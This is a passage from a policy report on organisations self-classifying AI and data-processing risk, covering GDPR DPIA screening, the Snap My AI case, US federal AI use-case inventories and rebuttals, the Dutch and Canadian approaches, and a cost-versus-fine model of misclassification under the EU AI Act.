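| Automated decisions with serious effects | No | Only if managers adopt the scores without really deciding |
| Systematic monitoring | Arguable, since the assistant reads every message | Yes |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Probably, since messages may mention illness or union business | Probably |
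| Large scale | Unclear | Unclear |
| Combining datasets | No | Yes, if the scores also draw on records collected for other purposes |
| Vulnerable people | Yes, employees | Yes, employees |
| New technology | Probably | Probably |
| Preventing use of a right, service or contract | No | Possibly, if a low score can cost someone a new contract |

The summaries probably meet three criteria, so the company should do a DPIA before it turns the assistant on. The scores probably meet five or more. They also resemble one of the Working Party's examples, in which a company systematically monitors its employees' workstations and internet use. That monitoring meets only two criteria, systematic monitoring and vulnerable people, but the Working Party still considers a DPIA likely to be necessary.

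The GDPR does not define "large scale". The Working Party suggests considering the number of people, the amount and range of data, how long the processing lasts and the geographic area it covers. Processing every message that four hundred people send over several years involves relatively few people but a lot of data about each of them.

The company is more likely to make a mistake with the summaries, because they look like an upgrade to software it already has. It may not think to screen them at all. If it does, it could argue that they meet only one criterion instead of three, by claiming that its staff mostly discuss routine work and that AI summaries are no longer new in 2026.

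The second argument has some merit, because whether a technology is new depends on the state of technological knowledge. The first is weaker, since the company does not control what people write, and among 400 employees somebody will eventually mention a diagnosis. The remaining criterion is hard to dispute, since the Working Party names employees as potentially vulnerable because their employer's power over them can make it difficult to refuse.

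One careful reviewer could therefore count one criterion and another four for the same summaries. Under the rule of two, they would reach opposite conclusions, so the advice to do a DPIA in unclear cases matters more here than the exact count.

The company also cannot use the AI Act's risk tier to decide whether it needs a DPIA. Annex III lists assessing workers' performance but not summarising messages, so the summaries are probably not high-risk under the Act, even though they probably need a DPIA. A company that takes "not high-risk" in the supplier's brochure to mean that it needs no DPIA has confused two tests. The AI Act's tier depends largely on the purpose the supplier states, while the GDPR test depends on what the company does with people's data.

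A DPIA would also give employees a chance to object, because the GDPR requires controllers to seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, where appropriate. If the company goes ahead despite objections, the Working Party expects it to record why. When the company adds the scores, it has to review the DPIA because the purpose has changed.

### When a high risk remains

Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before processing starts if the DPIA shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce enough. The text refers to processing that would result in a high risk "in the absence of measures" to mitigate it. Read literally, that could cover nearly every mandatory DPIA, since a DPIA is mandatory when a high risk is likely. The Working Party relies on the GDPR's recitals to interpret Article 36 as covering only the risk that remains after safeguards.

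Its example is personal data on laptops. If encryption, access controls and backups reduce the risk enough, the controller can go ahead without consulting anyone.

This interpretation makes sense, because regulators could not review every DPIA. But it also requires the controller to make a second classification, which determines whether anyone outside the organisation reads the DPIA. A controller can start processing if it rates the remaining risk "medium", but has to send the regulator the full DPIA if it rates the risk "high".

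One sign of an unacceptably high remaining risk is that people could suffer consequences they may not overcome, such as losing their job. If the company in the example used its scores to choose whom to dismiss, it would need a good reason to rate the remaining risk as medium. A promise that managers will "consider" the scores carefully would not be enough, because it does not explain how a manager would recognise a wrong score.

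Somebody would have to read the DPIAs to find out how often controllers get this rating wrong. The number of consultations is not enough, because a low number could mean either that safeguards usually work or that controllers write "medium" when they should write "high".

### Snap's My AI

One well-documented case is My AI, a chatbot that Snap built into its messaging app Snapchat using OpenAI's technology. Snap launched it for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) puts Snapchat's UK audience at 21 million monthly users in May 2023.

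Snap did carry out a DPIA, so it did not fail at the screening stage. The trouble lay in the assessment itself. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) dates the first version to 24 February, three days before the launch. Three more followed by 26 May. In October 2023, the ICO provisionally concluded that all four were inadequate. In its view, Snap had not:

- properly described how it used people's data to show them advertisements
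- considered how generative AI changed the data it processed
- assessed the risks of targeting 13- to 17-year-olds with marketing
- explained why it had removed a warning in the app against sharing confidential information

Between 1 March and 18 April, about 35.5% of My AI's daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17, compared with about 25.5% of daily active subscribers in March.

The first four versions also rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it as accepted. That rating appeared to require Snap to consult the ICO before the launch, but it did not. Snap later explained that it had settled on "medium" in meetings between 22 and 24 February, that the first DPIA recorded this incorrectly, and that nobody noticed when later versions repeated the mistake.

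The ICO found some inconsistency in the details Snap gave, and noted that an important error had remained through four rounds of a process Snap called rigorous. It still accepted Snap's explanation, which a senior executive had supported in a signed witness statement, and found no breach of Article 36.

On that account, the written rating was too high, so the case is not evidence that Snap understated the risk. It is still worrying that, for three months, nobody working on the DPIA noticed that its rating for teenagers called for a consultation that had not taken place. A reviewer who read only the document would also have got Snap's real classification wrong. An audit should therefore compare the rating in the file with minutes or other records from the time of the decision.

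Snap gave the ICO a fifth version of its DPIA for My AI on 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the launch. This version described the processing in much more detail, assessed the risks to teenagers specifically and explained how far each safeguard would reduce them. The ICO found it compliant and so had no grounds for its proposed order, which would have stopped Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until it had an adequate DPIA. The ICO made no final finding that the earlier versions broke the law, so the case should not count as a confirmed breach.

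The investigation also shows how hard it can be to see a DPIA. Snap met the ICO on 20 April, the day after releasing My AI to everyone in the UK. When the ICO then asked informally for the DPIA, Snap declined, calling it a "live document". On 19 May the ICO issued a formal demand, which a parent, journalist or competitor has no power to do. It did not have unredacted copies of all four versions until 5 June.

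The ICO first treated both Snap Inc. and its UK subsidiary as controllers, which would make both responsible for the DPIA, but later concluded that Snap Inc. alone decided why and how to process the data. In a large group of companies, each could easily assume that another had done the screening.

### A single EU list

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. A compromise text that the Council of the EU prepared in early 2026 would replace the national lists of processing that needs a DPIA with a single EU list. It would also require a list of processing that needs no DPIA, which is optional today. It would introduce a common template and method for DPIAs, with a review at least every three years.

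The main dispute has been about who controls the lists. Under the Commission's proposal, the EDPB would prepare them, but the Commission could change them before adopting them. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported common lists but objected to the Commission's power to change them. Both want the EDPB to approve the lists itself, because it is independent and its members enforce the rules.

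Their most convincing point is about a parallel change to the rules for EU institutions, which would let the Commission help decide when those institutions need a DPIA. The Commission is one of them, so it would be shaping its own obligations. The Council's drafters seem to have accepted at least part of the criticism about the GDPR lists, since their text has the EDPB "establish" the lists, not just prepare them.

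A single list should help companies that work in several countries, because the same processing would no longer be on one country's list and missing from another's. The list of processing that needs no DPIA is riskier. It could spare many small organisations pointless paperwork, but a controller could also describe its software so that it seems to match an entry, much as a provider under the AI Act can call a ranking tool "preparatory". To prevent this, the entries would have to describe what the software does with people's data as well as what kind of product it is. For AI tools that appear between reviews, the controller would still have to apply the general test.

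None of these changes is in force. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council agreed its position in October 2026, but Parliament still had to agree its own before the two could negotiate. The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that EU leaders wanted all the pending simplification packages agreed before the end of the year, which now looks unlikely for this one. Even if adopted, the proposal would not change UK law.

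The EDPB has produced its own DPIA template, with predefined fields that prompt controllers for complete answers (EDPB, *Enhancing compliance and consistency*, 2026). Organisations do not have to use it, but national authorities planned to adopt it or align their own templates with it after a consultation that ended on 9 June.

A template like this might have helped with the early versions of Snap's DPIA, which left out things the ICO expected to find, but it doesn't help when a controller never starts a DPIA. A controller can also fill in every field without thinking hard about any of them, and the EDPB and EDPS warn against reducing the common method to a checklist exercise.

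### Why known cases give no error rate

Cases like Snap's cannot show how often controllers wrongly decide against a DPIA, because Snap decided to do one. The error rate depends mostly on controllers who should have done a DPIA and did not, and they may have no document to find. A regulator might hear about them only after a complaint or a data breach, or because the product is famous.

Collections of published DPIAs have the same problem. Every controller in them answered yes to the screening question, and publication is voluntary, so the more careful organisations are probably overrepresented. Researchers could use these documents to study how thorough DPIAs are, but not to estimate how many required DPIAs were never done.

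Fines are also a poor substitute. Under the EU GDPR, a company that skips a required DPIA, does it incorrectly or fails to consult the regulator risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the number of fines depends on how many investigators a regulator has and what they choose to investigate, so a country with more fines may just have a more active regulator. A company that corrects its DPIA during the investigation, as Snap did, may never be counted.

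Even with a complete count of missing DPIAs, researchers could not calculate how often required DPIAs are missing unless they also knew how many processing operations required one. No register records that number, because the GDPR leaves each controller to screen its own processing. As with the AI Act, researchers would have to start from the systems organisations use, apply the nine criteria to each, and then check whether the controller had done a DPIA.

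## Government agencies that rate their own systems

Government agencies provide the best public record of self-classification because some of them have to publish their choices. Most US federal agencies post a yearly inventory of their AI uses. It shows which uses the agency put in the higher of two risk tiers, and which ones belong there by default under the rules but were taken out by the agency. Anyone can therefore count how often agencies take uses out of the higher tier, but it is much harder to find out whether they were right to do so.

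### How a US agency chooses a tier

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rules for civilian agencies. Its current rules are in memorandum M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include people's civil rights, privacy, health, jobs and access to government services, as well as critical infrastructure.

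The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact. These include identifying criminal suspects, tracking people's location, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country, detecting fraud against government services, and screening job applicants.

To rebut the presumption, an agency official writes down why the use does not meet the definition and notifies the agency's chief AI officer, who can later decide that the use is high-impact. OMB sees the document only if it asks for it. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons, as far as law and policy allow.

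If a use remains classified as high-impact, the agency has to test the system, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and, where appropriate, let people appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do this or stop using the system. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the safeguards where feasible.

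The memorandum presumes that AI in 15 listed categories is high-impact, but the list covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which repeats the main test in the definition of high-impact AI. Read literally, the presumption never applies to a tool that the agency considers a minor input, so the agency could file that tool as "not high-impact" without writing a rebuttal. A footnote supports a different reading, since it describes AI that falls in a presumed category but fails the "principal basis" test. If some agencies follow the literal reading, their most doubtful ratings will not appear among the rebuttals.

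### What the 2025 inventory contains

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the register from OMB's data file, counts 445 as high-impact and another 110 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Agencies therefore rebutted the presumption for about 20% of these 555 uses. AI Analytics warns that searching the file for "high-impact" also finds the 110 rebutted uses, which could wrongly raise the high-impact count to 555.

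The share of high-impact uses differs enormously between agencies:

| Agency | All uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Some of this reflects the work the agencies do. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research, and that it found after an assessment that three uses it had flagged as potentially high-impact did not meet the criteria (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

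The gap between the two health agencies, 59% against 0.4%, is harder to explain. Some difference is to be expected, because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, whereas Health and Human Services mostly funds, regulates and studies health care. But the gap is so large that the two departments also seem to read the definition differently. According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, the high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs include a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for call centres. Veterans Affairs may be overclassifying tools like these, or Health and Human Services may be underclassifying similar ones. To find out, somebody would have to compare how staff in both departments use tools that do the same job.

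The inventory also has gaps. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their uses, and agencies that do can leave out important ones. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that Homeland Security's inspector general found in February 2025 that the department had initially left out 66 uses, including the facial recognition system used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

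### Why Homeland Security rebuts so often

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) accounts for many of the 110 rebuttals. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and 108 as not high-impact (FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026)). It used the same process in 2024 under the Biden administration's rules, which called the higher tier "safety- and/or rights-impacting".

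| Inventory | In the higher tier | Rebutted | Share rebutted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security, December 2024 | 39 | 27 | 41% |
| Homeland Security, January 2026 | 51 | 46 | 47% |
| All agencies, 2025 | 445 | 110 | 20% |

Without Homeland Security, the rate for the rest of the government would be roughly 14%.

New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) reports that the department first put 33% of its uses in the higher tier in 2024, then downgraded several immigration tools and ended at 20%. The 33% seems to include every use that the rules presumed to be in the higher tier because of its category, before anyone had studied it, rather than reflect an earlier rating by officials. New America counts 198 uses in that inventory. The 39 confirmed uses are 20% of that total, and adding the 27 for which the presumption was rebutted makes 66, or 33%.

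*AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024) gives the Department of Homeland Security's account of its ratings. Eric Hysen was the department's chief AI officer and made the final decisions. A senior official in each part of the department first reviewed its AI uses with lawyers and subject experts. The department's offices for technology, privacy, and civil rights and civil liberties then checked those ratings before Hysen saw them. Hysen argued that the number of rebuttals was high because the presumption covered many uses in law enforcement, travel and immigration, and almost all of the department's work is in those areas.

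One of the rebutted uses checks whether a photo uploaded for a work permit card is good enough to print. If it isn't, the applicant gets a warning and can send another photo or ignore the warning. The check does not affect the decision on the permit. This use came under the presumption because it involves biometrics and access to an immigration service, but an appeal process would seem to add little.

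An agency's rebuttal rate doesn't show how often it misclassifies its systems. Suppose a presumption covers 100 uses, of which only 55 meet the definition. An agency that makes no mistakes will rebut the presumption for the other 45. Another agency might rebut it for only 10, all wrongly, and a third might rebut none because it never noticed that the presumption applied. The third agency would have the lowest rebuttal rate but could have the most errors. A high rebuttal rate may also mean that the list of presumed uses is too broad and that the people who wrote it should narrow it.

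The rate still helps auditors decide where to look. An auditor with time to review 20 Homeland Security files should take some from the rebutted group, because the rules mark those uses as likely to be high-impact and the agency should have a written reason for each. The rest should come from the 108 that the department rated not high-impact, where a wrong rating might have no written reason.

### What counts as "a principal basis"

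Most of Homeland Security's rebuttals in January 2026 rested on the claim that the AI only supports a decision and is not a principal basis for it. How many of these rebuttals are right depends largely on the meaning of "principal basis", which OMB has not defined.

Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argues that Homeland Security has applied the high-impact test too narrowly, in many cases treating human review of an output as enough to avoid the higher tier. Part of the test is whether the output is "a principal basis" for a decision. The article reads "a" to mean that a decision can have several principal bases, so the output need only be an important factor, not the predominant one. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, which supports part of this criticism.

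The two sides disagree about the department's surveillance towers, which stand along the border and use AI to tell people from objects of a similar shape. Hysen decided that the AI was not a principal basis for anything that affects rights, because agents look at every image before they act. He would have decided differently if the software predicted who belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts sent out agents automatically. Just Security replies that the whole purpose of the towers is to start a chain of events that ends with agents detaining people.

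Hysen has the better argument about the AI itself. An agent who looks at the picture can see at once whether the software has mistaken a cow for a person, so a false alert should do little harm. Just Security's objection is about the operation, which would affect people's rights just as much if agents watched the cameras themselves. Its preferred rule would treat any AI used in immigration work as affecting rights, which would put the photo check in the higher tier too. An agency can also apply the safeguards without the higher-tier label. Hysen told Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to apply the required safeguards to the towers anyway because of the public interest.

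The department has sometimes read the phrase more broadly. ICE's Hurricane Score estimated how likely a person released from immigration detention was to break the terms of release. Officers were supposed to consider it alongside many other factors, and the score did not recommend detention. Hysen still put it in the higher tier because it was one of the factors that informed officers' decisions. The review that followed found that ICE had not tested the score enough for bias. The department then did further testing and reported finding no demographic bias. If Hysen had accepted that a score is harmless when officers also consider other factors, the gap in testing might have gone unnoticed.

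### The ELITE case

The department's most disputed rebuttal concerns ELITE, and the Hurricane Score is a useful comparison for it. ELITE is a tool from the software company Palantir that ICE has used since June 2025. It uses language models to extract people's addresses from criminal records and warrants, and ICE officers use the results to find people they want to arrest.

DHS gives its full justification in the inventory entry *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (ELITE). It argues that the system's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", that officers validate them before acting, and that enforcement decisions rest on the whole investigation. On this view, the software no more decides whom to arrest than would a clerk who copied addresses from warrants by hand. The argument resembles the EU exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

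Another field in the entry, however, describes the outputs as "enriched leads", which officers review to see which are actionable and then share between offices to coordinate operations. A lead is more than an address, because it suggests that officers should go and find somebody. The justification also concludes that ELITE is not "a primary basis for enforcement actions", which differs from the rule's wording and is arguably harder to meet.

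Even if ELITE only extracts addresses, it could pick up an old one and lead officers to the home of someone who has nothing to do with the case. The risk depends on how reliably officers check the original document first. The entry states that they do check it, but gives no evidence. Because the department rebutted the presumption that the tool was high-impact, it did not have to test the tool and monitor its effects. Doing so would have helped to show whether the checks work, and could have supported the rebuttal.

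ELITE's tier therefore remains uncertain. The rebuttal is plausible for the address extraction alone, but the leads look closer to a principal basis for sending officers to a particular address. A reviewer would need to know how many leads officers reject and how often they catch a wrong address before acting on it.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, because AI often informs a person who then decides. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would have put ELITE in the higher tier with little dispute, but also many much less important tools, such as software that sorts case files before an officer reads them. OMB could limit the extra work by requiring fewer safeguards for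 tools that affect a decision only slightly.

A system can also leave the tier without a rebuttal if the agency decides that it is not AI. Homeland Security used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which recommends certain decisions about detaining people after an immigration arrest. Hysen concluded that the program only applies rules written by people and is therefore not AI. The conclusion looks right, because the federal definition excludes such systems. But it means that a program that makes recommendations about detention is missing from both the inventory and the 27 rebuttals of 2024, even though the inventory includes software that checks passport-style photos.

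### Advice to rate hiring tools lower

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told other agencies that they were often rating the risk of hiring software too high (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). M-25-21 presumes that AI used in federal employment decisions is high-impact, but OPM concludes that four uses usually are not: creating job announcements, supporting the evaluation of applicants, reviewing files before an offer, and analysing hiring metrics.

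OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. This concern is reasonable, because an agency that tests and assesses a tool for drafting job advertisements as if the tool decided who gets hired is wasting time that it could spend on riskier systems.

OPM's advice on evaluating applicants is weaker. It reasons that an AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the output. OPM says the official's review gives the decision its own justification, so this is not simply an exemption for human oversight.

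That may be true of the people who get the job. Suppose 400 people apply and the software ranks them. An official who carefully reads the top 20 applications has independently reviewed those, but nobody has reviewed the other 380, which were rejected mainly because of their ranking. To meet OPM's condition, the agency would have to review low-ranked applicants properly as well, and the software would save much less time.

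Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy non-profit, called the guidance generally positive because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he worried about the part on evaluating applicants, since a summary or recommendation about a candidate is likely to strongly influence the decision. He pointed out that the high-impact label does not stop an agency from using a tool. OPM's memo says this too, which weakens its suggestion that the label keeps agencies from using AI.

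ICE had already taken the stricter view in its January 2026 inventory, where it gave a high-impact rating to an AI tool that scored applicants' résumés. ICE was still working on the tests and assessments at the time, and by July it had retired the tool. Under OPM's memo, another agency could now rate a similar tool as not high-impact, as long as an official reviews the results. Auditors who compare the two ratings should check their dates before calling either an error.

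### Uses that changed tier

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses in the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those in the higher tier in 2024, 175 (85%) stayed there and 32 moved down. Only eight uses moved up from the lower tier. Nine of the 32 downgrades were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including software that helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. Agencies made more than half of the downgrades because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

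Downgrades outnumbered upgrades four to one, but this is not clear evidence of a push towards the lower tier, because the rules changed between the two inventories. Brookings describes the 2024 rules as covering uses that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is broader than the newer test of being a principal basis for it. An agency could have moved a tool down because the new rule covers fewer uses. Such a downgrade would not show that either rating was wrong, as with medical software that changed class under a new law.

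The change of rules probably does not explain all 32 reclassifications. The 2024 definitions that Just Security quotes already used "a principal basis". The broader wording seems to have determined which uses were presumed to belong in the higher tier, not which ones stayed there after a review. Some of the 32 tools therefore met a similar test for the higher tier in 2024 but not a year later. The agency may have changed how it used them, corrected an overclassification or become less strict.

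The comparison also leaves out many uses, because Brookings could match only 207 of the 351 that agencies had put in the higher tier in 2024. If an agency renamed a tool when it changed the tier, the tool would not appear in the comparison. Permanent identification numbers would solve this, but not every agency keeps them.

In July 2026 Homeland Security revised its inventory, and this time the rules had stayed the same. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the new version with the one from January:

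| Use | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | Down from high-impact | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database (Citizenship and Immigration Services) | Down from high-impact | It is an advanced search function, not a principal basis for a decision |
| Answer Engine (Transportation Security Administration) | Up to high-impact | None |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Still high-impact, but moved back from deployed to pilot | None |

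CBP gave no reason for the downgrade, which is a fault even if the new tier is correct, because M-25-21 calls for a public justification. CBP also deleted the safeguards it had reported for the tool in January. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this perhaps the most troubling entry, because CBP had done the work and then removed the evidence.

The visa database's lower tier at least has a reason that can be checked, though the reason is not entirely convincing. Officers who screen visa applications use the database's facial recognition to detect fraud. Reporting that two photographs show the same person involves a judgement that could lead an officer to suspect fraud, so it is more than a search like finding an application by its number. The department would need to explain what officers do with a match before an outsider could accept the lower tier.

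ICE got a similar result for its licence plate reader without changing the tier. The tool had been in operation since September 2025, but ICE now describes it as a pilot and has deleted its entries on safeguards, which were all marked "in progress". Pilots can be exempt from the safeguards, and without that exemption ICE would have had to complete them by April or stop using the tool. Checking only the tier would miss this change, so a reviewer should also ask when a "pilot" began, how many people it affects and when it will end.

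The Answer Engine is the only use that moved to a higher risk tier. It supports airport security screening and went live in June 2026. Bowman took the change as a sign that reclassification can work. He also questioned the claim that an appeal process was not applicable, since the tool could contribute to stopping someone from travelling.

In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security decided that a real-time translation tool ICE was developing did not affect rights, partly because staff would not rely on it alone for anything vital. The July 2026 inventory lists as high-impact a real-time translation service that ICE uses in immigration interviews, and dates its first use to June 2025. If this is the same tool, the department reversed its rating. The 2024 rating might still have been right at the time, since the tool was not yet in use and its role in interviews may have been unclear.

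### An inspector general who disagreed

Nearly all these ratings come from the agencies themselves. A rare exception is a September 2026 advisory on the Small Business Administration (SBA), described in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The SBA's inspector general, who works within the agency but independently of its management, looked at a pilot that uses AI to find fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, although managers said it was not.

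The inspector general has the stronger case. M-25-21 lists detecting fraudulent use of government services among the uses presumed to be high-impact, and separately mentions decisions about loans. If the model's flag leads to an investigation of the borrower, its output looks like a principal basis for that investigation. A use can be high-impact even if the AI does not make the final decision, so the managers would not escape the rating by replying, as they might, that an investigator still has to find evidence. Calling the system a pilot would not help them either, because agencies must list and rate pilots even if they are exempt from the safeguards.

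The SBA agreed with all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses, but this falls just short of admitting that the managers' rating was wrong. The case is still closer to a confirmed underclassification than any rebuttal in the inventory. It would not have appeared in a count of rebuttals because the SBA had not listed the pilot in the inventory.

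OMB could learn much more about the accuracy of the ratings without a new law, because it can already request the written determination behind each of the 110 rebuttals. Independent reviewers could estimate how many rebuttals were wrong by reading those documents and testing a sample of the tools. To estimate the overall error rate, they would also need to check a sample of the roughly 3,000 uses that agencies rated as ordinary. Even a low error rate in that group could mean more errors than there are wrong rebuttals.

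The high-impact label does not guarantee protection, either. OMB requires agencies to report on testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact uses that they have fully deployed (OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025)). Brookings found that more than 85% of these deployed uses lacked some of the required information in the 2025 inventory. When an agency rates a tool honestly but leaves the other fields blank, the public cannot tell what it has done about the risk.

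### The Dutch survey

The Netherlands Court of Audit took a different approach in 2024, when it asked government bodies which AI Act tier each of their systems belonged to. For the 287 systems they were using or trying out, the answers were:

| Tier | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 155 | 54% |
| Limited risk | 60 | 21% |
| High-risk | 30 | 10% |
| Unknown | 42 | 15% |

The Dutch 10% is hard to compare with the 12% of uses that US agencies call high-impact, because the two sets of rules cover different uses and "principal basis" has no exact equivalent in the AI Act. The Dutch bodies were also predicting a tier under rules that did not yet apply to them.

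The "unknown" answers are a strength of the Dutch survey because they show an auditor which 42 systems have no tier, and the auditor can ask about those first. A US official has to choose between high-impact, not high-impact and a rebutted presumption, so an official who is unsure may guess.

The bodies had carried out a risk assessment for only 132 of the 287 systems. Since they gave a tier for 245, they must have classified at least 113 systems without one. This can be reasonable, because an official can see without an assessment that a spelling checker is on none of the AI Act's lists. But if a system selects people for a fraud inspection, a tier given without an assessment has little to support it.

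The auditors did not verify the answers, so the survey measures what government bodies believed about their systems. Three Dutch bodies put the same fingerprint software in three different tiers. More reassuringly, CBP and ICE both rate Mobile Fortify, an app that checks people's faces and fingerprints against government records, as high-impact in the US inventory. But the two agencies are in the same department and may well have consulted each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent bodies.

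### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal officials fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the resulting score puts the system in one of four impact levels, so officials don't choose the level directly. An official who wants to argue that the software merely "supports" a decision must do so in their answers to particular questions.

A Canadian score should be easier to review than an American rebuttal, because a reviewer can find the answer that seems wrong and see whether correcting it changes the level. Disputing an American rebuttal means arguing about the meaning of "a principal basis". Two Canadian departments with similar systems can also compare their forms line by line.

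But a score can look more objective than it is. If an official misunderstands what the system does, the questionnaire turns that misunderstanding into a precise number. When a score is near the boundary between two levels, one doubtful answer can change the level, so a reviewer should start with the scores just below a boundary.

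## Why self-classification may lean towards the lower tier

An organisation that chooses its own tier also pays for the duties that come with it, so it has a financial reason to choose a low tier. The strength of that reason depends on what the higher tier costs and the consequences of being caught misclassifying. Nobody has measured this effect under the AI Act, but economists have measured something similar in banks that rate the risk of their own loans.

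### A model of cost and penalty

Suppose a provider knows that its system is high-risk and cares only about money. Let C be the cost of complying with the high-risk rules, F the fine for misclassifying the system, and p the chance that an authority finds the error and imposes the fine. The lower tier is cheaper on average if

p × F < C

The break-even chance of detection is therefore C / F. If the real chance is lower than this, the provider saves money by misclassifying.

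For a 50-person firm with one product, C is €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, according to the 2021 estimate. F depends on the firm's size. Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for breaching a provider's obligations is €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover. The higher of the two applies to large companies, and the lower applies to small and medium-sized firms. The July 2026 amendment extended the lower ceiling to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger than medium-sized firms.

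| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Break-even chance, counting only the fine | Break-even chance if the firm must also comply once caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million | €150,000 | None | 59–68% |
| €20 million | €600,000 | 36–53% | 26–35% |
| €50 million | €1.5 million | 14–21% | 13–18% |

At €5 million, the maximum fine would cost less than complying, even if the provider were certain to be fined. The last column is more realistic, because an authority that catches the provider will also order it to meet the requirements. The provider then pays both the fine and the cost of compliance (F + C), so the break-even chance of being caught is C / (F + C).

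Without the lower ceiling, the €5 million firm could face a €15 million fine, and its break-even chance would be about 1% to 2%, counting only the fine. Such a fine would bankrupt it, so legislators had a good reason to protect small firms, but the protection leaves a weak deterrent. Authorities may consider how much a firm saved by breaking the rules, yet they cannot fine this firm more than €150,000 even if it saved €216,000. Read literally, the rule sets a maximum fine of zero for a startup that had no turnover in the previous year.

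Whether a provider is fined can also depend on its intent. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, a provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. A provider with a plausible excuse may get only a deadline to comply. If authorities could prove intent in a quarter of the cases they found, the €20 million firm's break-even chance would rise from 26% to 59%, using the lower cost estimate. But Article 99 lists negligence as a factor in setting fines, so an authority might still be able to fine a careless provider.

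Compliance also costs money every year, while the firm might pay the fine only once. The estimate includes €71,400 a year in continuing costs, which brings the five-year total to at least €502,000. For the €20 million firm, that is 84% of the maximum fine. If authorities had a 10% chance of finding the error each year, they would have only a 41% chance of finding it within five years.

### How reliable the cost estimate is

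The cost estimate is much less certain than its figures make it seem. It comes from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which relied heavily on two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips. Cobbaert described a company of 100 people launching a medical device. The study then adjusted his figures for smaller firms by assuming that half of most set-up and audit costs did not depend on company size. At a workshop, six of 11 respondents thought Cobbaert's figures were the most realistic.

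The estimate assumes that the firm has no quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and maintaining its products. It also assumes that a notified body audits the firm, although most providers of Annex III systems can check their own compliance. Changing these assumptions lowers the cost considerably:

| 50-person firm, first year | With a notified body | Without its fees |
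|---|---|---|
| No quality system yet | €216,000–319,000 | About €156,000–231,000 |
| Quality system in place | €159,000–202,000 | About €99,000–114,000 |

The last column subtracts the notified body's fees from the totals in the researchers' cost table. The €99,000 may still be too high, because it includes €62,400 for someone to maintain the quality system. The researchers acknowledge that a firm with an existing system already bears this cost. Excluding that €62,400, the extra cost falls to roughly €37,000 to €52,000. If the fine is the only penalty counted, the €5 million firm would then break even at a 25% to 35% chance of detection.

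Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The researchers priced the firm's own labour at €32 an hour, which most workshop participants considered too little for AI specialists. They did not count sales lost while a firm waits for certification. The estimate covers the quality system and the assessment but leaves out some of the work of meeting the requirements, such as improving the training data.

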